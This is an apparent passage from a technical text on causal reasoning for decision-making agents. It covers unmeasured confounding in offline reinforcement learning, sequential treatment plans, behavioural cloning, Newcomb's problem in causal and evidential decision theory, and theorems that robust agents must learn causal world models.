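Logged data often omit variables that affected both the decision and the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of drivers who brake because of unrecorded road conditions that also cause accidents. Managers set prices using their own judgment of the market, which may also go unrecorded. In hospital records, doctors withdraw treatment from patients who are moving to comfort care, and a program trained on these records might recommend withdrawing treatment from others. Liao and colleagues use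 instruments and proxy variables to compensate for the missing information, and they combine several datasets when no single one is enough. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a proxy-based method earned 65 per cent more reward than standard learning under confounding, in test environments they built themselves. Both approaches replace one untestable assumption with another, though the new one may be easier to defend.

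### Sequences of decisions

A doctor who treats a chronic illness makes many decisions, each after seeing the results of the earlier ones. *Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions* (Dawid and Didelez, 2012) gives the example of patients on anticoagulants, whose dose depends on regular blood tests. A fixed plan sets every dose in advance. An adaptive plan raises the dose for patients whose blood clots too fast and lowers it for those whose blood clots too slowly. The best plan is almost always adaptive, but adaptive plans are harder to evaluate than fixed ones.

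In 1995 Pearl and Robins gave a graphical test for fixed plans. For each action, we delete the arrows out of that action and the arrows into all later actions. The observations and actions recorded before the action must then block every path from it to the outcome. For an adaptive plan, we keep the arrows from the observations the plan uses into later actions, and these arrows can open new paths.

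The pair of coin models from the proof of the Tian–Pearl theorem also shows the difference. Doctors decide whether to give a patient a first drug (X1, which replaces X). They then run a test (M) and choose between two antibiotics, numbered 0 and 1 (X2), usually picking the one whose number matches the test result. Only one of the antibiotics works for a given patient, and nobody records which. Its number, N, replaces the outcome in the earlier models.

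Suppose that 90 per cent of patients recover if they get the antibiotic that works for them and 10 per cent if they get the other. In the records of both models, N always equals M, so following the test seems to work very well. If a program gives everyone the first drug and then follows the test, N still always equals M in one model, and 90 per cent of patients recover. In the other model, N equals M only half the time, so the test is useless and 50 per cent recover. The value of this adaptive plan is therefore not identifiable, although the value of any plan that fixes both drugs in advance is identifiable and is 50 per cent in both models.

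The graph has the arrows X1 → Y, M → X2, X2 → Y, X1 ↔ M and M ↔ Y. Under a fixed plan, the only back-door path from X1 to Y is X1 ↔ M ↔ Y, and the collider M blocks it. Under the adaptive plan, there is a second back-door path, X1 ↔ M → X2 → Y, which is open.

Dawid and Didelez prove that a simpler check is enough when every action may depend on everything recorded so far, as an optimal plan requires. The check is that, given the recorded history, each new observation has the same distribution whether the doctors or the plan chose the earlier actions. In the example, recovery fails this check because the antibiotic that the test points to works 90 per cent of the time in the records but may work only half the time under the plan.

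Pearl had suggested evaluating an adaptive plan by finding the conditional effect of its actions given the observations and the distribution of those observations under the plan. The conditional effects alone are not enough. Suppose that recovery depends only on whether a patient is stable after a week and on the treatment given then, and that no hidden cause links these to recovery. We can then compute recovery rates from the records, say 90 per cent for stable patients and 50 per cent for the rest under the treatment the plan would choose. But if something unrecorded influenced both the first week's treatment and the patient's state at the end of it, we can't compute the share of patients who would be stable if the plan chose the first treatment. The plan's overall recovery rate is 0.5 plus 0.4 times that share, so we can't compute it either.

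Knowing both the conditional effect and the distribution of the test results is always enough to compute a plan's value, but Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, a conference paper from 2008, shows that it is not always necessary. In his example, a plan uses a test to choose the second of three treatments. That treatment affects the outcome only by influencing which third treatment the doctors choose. Because the plan also chooses the third treatment, neither the second treatment nor the test affects the outcome. The plan's value can therefore be computed even though only the conditional effect is identifiable.

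To apply Tian's condition, we take the graph as it would be under the plan and keep only the observations that are ancestors of the outcome in that graph. The plan's value is identifiable if the joint effect of the actions on the outcome and those observations is identifiable. Tian conjectured that the condition is also necessary, and Bareinboim and colleagues state it as necessary and sufficient. The ID algorithm can therefore decide whether a graph and a log are enough to evaluate a given plan.

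Estimation gets harder as sequences of decisions grow, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps, a record that agrees with the new policy throughout has a weight of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

### When the program sees less than the records contain

Sometimes a log contains everything that mattered, but the program can't use all of it when making decisions. For example, a hospital may bar a program from using patients' social circumstances, or the laboratory results may arrive too late. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. People commonly delete the unavailable columns from the training data, so that the program trains on exactly the information it will have. In our hospital, deleting the severity column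 would repeat the original mistake.

The correct method uses the severity column to compute the weights but not to make decisions. Each weight is the probability of the action under a policy that doesn't use severity, divided by the probability that the doctors, who knew the severity, would take it. The estimates are then 0.70 for giving everyone the drug and 0.55 for giving it to nobody. The method still requires the log to include every confounder.

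The missing information also limits how well a policy can perform. Suppose that the hospital has enough of the drug for only half its patients. A program with data on severity gives the drug to the severely ill, and 65 per cent of all patients recover. A program without that data can only choose at random, and 62.5 per cent recover. Kim and colleagues prove that one part of their learned policy's shortfall shrinks as the log grows, while another part, equivalent to these 2.5 points, does not. Because the log contains the missing variable, they can estimate the second part in advance by learning one policy with the variable and one without it on half the data, then comparing the two on the other half. A hospital could then weigh 25 extra recoveries per thousand patients against the cost of assessing severity in time.

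The same gap appears when a program copies an expert. In behavioural cloning, a program learns how often the expert takes each action in each situation and acts with the same frequencies. This is attractive when nobody can write down a good measure of success. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. If the driver brakes because of ice that the car's sensors don't register, the car will learn to brake about as often as the driver but at the wrong times. In the hospital without its severity column, a clone of the doctors would give the drug to a random half of patients and achieve 0.625, against the doctors' 0.64. The loss would be far greater with two antibiotics that each work on only one of two equally common infections. Doctors who recognise the infection would always choose correctly, while a clone that can't recognise it would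 be right half the time.

Copying is safe if the variables that the clone observes, Z, block every back-door path from the action to the outcome. Rule 2 then says that an action has the same result in a given situation whether the expert or the clone takes it. Since the clone takes each action as often as the expert in each situation, the overall results are the same:

Σ_z P(z) Σ_x P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(y)

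The argument uses no data on Y, so it also applies to unrecorded outcomes. Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when cloning can match the expert, and show that a program with some knowledge of what counts as success can do better than the expert.

### Confounded Pong

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) tested how hidden confounding affects a standard learning method in video games. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth across the screen. The demonstrator was a program that played very well and could see the whole screen. The learner watched the demonstrator's games with part of the screen masked, including the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and couldn't return it. Shots to the centre therefore looked better than they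 were to the learner, which couldn't see the opponent.

The deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action from the screen. Li and colleagues trained two versions of it on these recordings and a third by having it play the masked game. None learned to play well, and the recordings made learning worse.

Li and colleagues' own method assumes the worst about everything the recordings don't show. For the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose a given action in the current state, it uses the rewards that followed. For the rest, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. The result is a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve after that action, and the program picks the action with the highest bound. In Pong, the learned policy attended to its own paddle and the ball. The researchers ran the method on twelve games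 and report that it beat the standard network in all of them when the demonstrator could see more than the learner.

This is good evidence that worst-case reasoning can help in games where the researchers created the confounding themselves, but such reasoning does not always find the better action. Without the severity column, the hospital data give lower bounds on the recovery rate of 0.29 if everyone gets the drug and 0.35 if nobody does, so a program that picked the action with the higher bound would also withhold the drug. The bound would, however, guarantee a recovery rate of at least 35 per cent, whereas the estimate from the raw comparison was 70 per cent.

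### Experimenting instead

A system that can act may be able to avoid this problem by trying actions and observing the results. When a program chooses actions by its own rule, using only what it observes, nothing unrecorded can influence its choices. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data collected this way satisfy the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, whatever the graph. The program could also use such data to evaluate policies other than the one it followed.

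This is a strong reply in the hospital's case. A trial that gave the drug to 250 randomly chosen patients and withheld it from another 250 would almost certainly show that the drug helps, though about 38 fewer patients would recover than if all 500 were treated. A website testing two page layouts would risk even less.

Other experiments cost far more. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a survey of trials for drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016, which put the median cost at $41,117 per patient. At that price, the 500-patient trial would cost over $20 million. Assigning people to smoke would be unethical, and a self-driving car can't safely learn about braking on ice by trying not to brake. In the theory of online learning, the reward lost by experimenting instead of choosing the best action from the start is called regret. Good methods make the average regret per decision shrink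 towards zero, but they can still make a fatal mistake early on.

A program that starts from a confounded log to save on experiments can do worse than one that starts with no data. Suppose the hospital's program adds each new result to the thousand old records and always picks the action with the higher average so far. It begins by withholding the drug. As 55 per cent of the new patients recover, the average for untreated patients falls from 0.70, but it drops below the treated patients' 0.58 only after 2,000 patients. By then, about 300 people who would have recovered with the drug have not. With a log of 100,000 records, switching to the drug would take 200,000 patients.

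Bareinboim and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with two actions, which produced a reward 40 and 30 per cent of the time. In the confounded records, the better action had never produced a reward and the worse one had done so 37.5 per cent of the time. A learner that began with 5,000 of these records favoured the worse action and did not fully correct the error until the end of 10,000 rounds. Without the records, the same learner found the better action early.

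They recommend using the records only to bound each action's payoff. In the simulation, the records show that the better action's payoff is between 0 and 80 per cent and the worse one's is between 30 and 50. A learner that starts with these bounds doesn't need to try the worse action repeatedly to rule out a payoff of 70 per cent. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that it does better than a learner that starts without them.

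## An agent that computes the effects of its own actions

Once the hospital's program decides who gets the drug, X is the program's own choice, and it compares its options by comparing P(Y | do(X=1)) with P(Y | do(X=0)). The formulas stay the same. The truncated factorisation removes the factor for X, which is now the probability that the program will choose each action, so the program can compute the effects of its actions without predicting its own behaviour.

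This is convenient, because it is unclear what probability an agent should give to an action while still deciding whether to take it. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid assigns no probability to the action. He imagines having a headache and deciding whether to take two aspirins. He has one probability distribution for how long the headache would last if he took them and another for if he didn't, and he picks the action whose distribution he prefers.

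### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether agents should use do() for their own actions. Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action a by P(outcome | do(a)). Under evidential decision theory, it uses P(outcome | a), so it treats its own action as evidence about the world.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a paper first published in 2015, compare the two on a graph in which a hidden state S influences both the action A and the outcome O, and A also influences O:

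P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(o | s, a)

P(o | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) P(o | s, a)

The formulas differ only in how they weight each hidden state. To compute P(s | a), an evidential agent needs to know how likely it is to take each action in each state. It also can't evaluate an action it is certain not to take, so Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability. By Rule 2 of the do-calculus, the two formulas agree if no back-door path from the action to the outcome is open.

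The standard example of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If you start out thinking that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, the average payoffs are:

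| | Causal: P(full) = 0.5 either way | Evidential: P(full) = 0.99 or 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

A causal agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about the opaque box, because the two together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

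Both columns could describe real data. If an experimenter waited until the predictor had filled the boxes and then told people by coin toss what to take, those who took both boxes would be $1,000 richer on average than those who took one. Among people who choose for themselves, those who take one box would be $979,000 richer on average. We can use the do-calculus to work out which number is the effect of an intervention, but not which one a person should use when choosing. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one.

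Their other example makes evidential theory look worse. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Half the population has it, and 80 per cent of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Petting a kitten has a value of 1 and having the parasite has a value of −10. The expected value conditional on petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and conditional on not petting it is −2, so an evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent pets it, because the causal expected value is −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. Refusing to pet a kitten doesn't cure anyone, so the evidential agent seems to make the same mistake as withholding the hospital's drug because treated patients recover less often. Defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent can usually notice its own urge to pet the kitten. If the parasite affects petting only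 through this urge, conditioning on the urge blocks the back-door path, and an evidential agent would pet the kitten too.

### Sequences of actions

An agent that takes several actions can condition on its next action alone or on its whole policy. Everitt and colleagues show that this choice can change what an evidential agent does. In their example, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor. The visit removes the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. If the agent doesn't go, it may meet a kitten. Healthy people always meet one, but only 20 per cent of infected people do.

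Take 200 people who skip the doctor, half of them infected. Of the 100 infected people, 80 meet no kitten, 16 pet one and 4 leave one alone. Of the 100 healthy people, 20 pet the kitten and 80 leave it alone. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, but they value skipping the doctor differently:

- **Conditioning on the next action.** Skipping the doctor is not evidence of health, so the agent expects a 40 per cent chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean that it was infected. If it does meet a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of infection is 4 in 84. The value of skipping is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (4/84) × (−10) = −4.3. This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor.
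- **Conditioning on the whole policy.** The agent considers only people whose every action matches its plan. The model also gives people who meet no kitten a second action, an idle yes or no with equal chances, and the plan specifies "no". This leaves 40 of those 80 people, along with the 4 and the 80 who left a kitten alone. Of these 124 people, 44 are infected, so the value of skipping is −3.5, and the agent stays away from the doctor.

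Everitt and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the agent treats its own restraint around kittens as evidence that it is healthy. But the calculation depends on the idle action. Without it, all 80 people who met no kitten would match the plan, 84 of the 164 matching people would be infected, and skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1, so the agent would see the doctor. Their explanation fits better if the agent conditions on being someone who would leave a kitten alone, whether or not one appears. Then 20 infected and 80 healthy people remain, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

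Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because setting a later action doesn't change the probability of anything that happens before it. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on all of them. In this example, a causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one, so skipping the doctor is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4. The agent therefore sees the doctor.

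A causal agent may still pay to restrict its own later choices. Suppose that before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, it would take one box, the predictor would foresee this, and the agent would end up with $700,000. It values refusing at only $501,000, so it signs. An evidential agent expects $990,000 without the contract, so it refuses.

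### Intervening on the decision rule

The contract is worth $300,000 to a causal agent because it changes the agent's future choice before the predictor looks. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this by giving the agent's decision rule its own node. In a mechanised causal graph, every variable has an extra parent that stands for its mechanism, the conditional distribution that generates it. For a decision, the mechanism is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. These nodes resemble Dawid's regime nodes, but they can also influence one another.

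In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences the action directly. It also influences the prediction, because the predictor has studied how the agent decides. The action and the prediction then influence the payoff. An agent can use this graph in three ways:

- If it conditions on the action, the path action ← rule → prediction → payoff is open, and it takes one box.
- If it sets the action, it cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The action then carries no information about the prediction, and it takes both boxes.
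- If it sets the rule, it changes the action and the prediction together. A rule of taking one box yields $990,000 and a rule of taking both yields $11,000, so it takes one box.

Setting the rule is an ordinary causal intervention, such as reprogramming the agent before the predictor examines it. Someone who favours taking both boxes can accept these figures and still object that a person standing in front of the boxes can no longer change what the predictor saw. The disagreement is over whether a choice should count as setting the act or setting the rule that produces it.

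In a second version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that you would take one box on seeing it there. Conditioning on seeing the million blocks the path through the prediction, so causal and evidential agents take both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the million out, so they average about $11,000. An agent that follows the rule "take one box if the million is there, otherwise take the thousand" averages $990,010. To arrive at this rule, an agent must choose among rules and also ignore what it has seen when comparing them. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory that does this updateless.

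In this version, the prediction has to depend on the rule, not on the act. If it depended on the act, each would depend on the other, which makes a cycle. Someone who took one box only when the million was missing would also make every prediction wrong.

Deciding whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself raises a different problem. If intervening on your rule changes only your own program, your copy behaves as before and you do better by betraying it. If the intervention changes what the shared code does wherever that code runs, your copy changes too and you do better by cooperating. Functional decision theory uses the second kind of intervention, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical, though they concede that nobody knows, even in principle, how to measure its effects. An evidential agent can learn what it needs from records of similar agents, and a causal agent can learn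 from a trial that assigns actions or rules at random, but no trial can make the same code do something different everywhere. The problem matters more for AI systems than for people, because developers can copy a program exactly and other agents may be able to read it.

### What a robust agent must have learned

All these calculations start from a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent needs one to act well when its environment changes. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible average in the changed environment. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. If the agent has no regret, its choices determine the causal graph and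 all its probabilities exactly. The errors grow with regret, at first in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may omit weak influences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. In the hospital example, each of the two antibiotics cures 90 per cent of patients who need it and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose that a program can't tell which patient needs which, and that 80 per cent of people who have been abroad need antibiotic 1. We tell the program that everyone was sent abroad and that a random share 1 − q of them was then given the infection that antibiotic 0 cures. Now 0.8q of the patients need antibiotic 1. An optimal program prescribes it if this share is above one half, so it switches at q = 0.625. An observer who knows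 the cure rates can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the figure of 0.8.

The observer can then repeat the test with everyone kept at home. If the estimate changes to 0.2, travel influences infection. If infection influenced travel instead, keeping people at home would not change the estimate. The observer can distinguish these two cases from the program's choices, but not from records of who travelled and who was infected. A program with regret as high as 0.04 might switch slightly too early or too late, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

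The theorem has several assumptions:

- The observer knows the payoff function, and the agent's action does not influence any other variable that affects the payoff.
- The best action depends on the environment. The hospital's drug fails this condition if only the mix of severe and mild cases can change, because it is better for both. A program that always prescribed it would have no regret and would not need to know anything about severity.
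- The agent does well under every mixture of interventions that set or transform single variables, including variables it can't observe, and also when some of its inputs are missing.
- Someone tells the agent which change has occurred. Doing without this information is harder, so an agent that can manage without it must know at least as much.

The theorem also excludes a set of finely tuned environments with zero volume, much as Meek's theorem does for faithfulness.

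Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means that no method can reliably produce such a robust agent from observational data without assumptions that rule out the wrong models.

### Later theorems

Agents usually do change their environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents, for example a robot that moves tools around a factory. An earlier short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), assumed optimal agents and some prior knowledge of the graph around the decision.

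In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They repeatedly have an agent choose between two incompatible goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and infer from its choices which goal is more likely to succeed. This lets them recover the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. If the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps, each recovered probability is off by at most 0.05. If it succeeds only a quarter as often as the best agent, the limit is 0.1. But the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals may contain no information about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. The recovered model also leaves some causal questions open, such as which of two variables that change at the same moment influences the other. Adapting to new environments therefore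 requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent must still learn its environment even if it randomises its actions and sees only part of that environment. The earlier theorems also assume that someone tells the agent its task or environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption, so any information about the world has to be in the agent's memory of what has happened to it.

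### What the theorems leave open about present systems

The theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and low regret under every change is a very demanding one. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. Their experiments, like those of Richens and colleagues, used small simulated environments. In one with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model on average from agents that failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the conditions could be looser in practice, but it is weak evidence about a language model working on the internet.

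We can learn much less about an agent from its good performance in a single environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how often each of two treatments works for its patients. Doctors then use it for people who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models both fit everything the AI has learned, but under one the first treatment would now work in 20 per cent of cases and the second in 80 per cent, while under the other the figures would be 80 and 40 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the AI's past choices which treatment it would pick for these patients.

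Saying that an agent "contains a causal model" means only that someone who could question the agent about enough situations could work out the model from its answers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that this doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Evidence of how an agent represents or uses a model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match.

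Levine lists a practical version of the theorem as an open problem. The recovery procedure assumes unlimited, exact answers about the agent's policy, and nobody has worked out how many ordinary experiments the procedure would need. The observer must also know the agent's goal, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.
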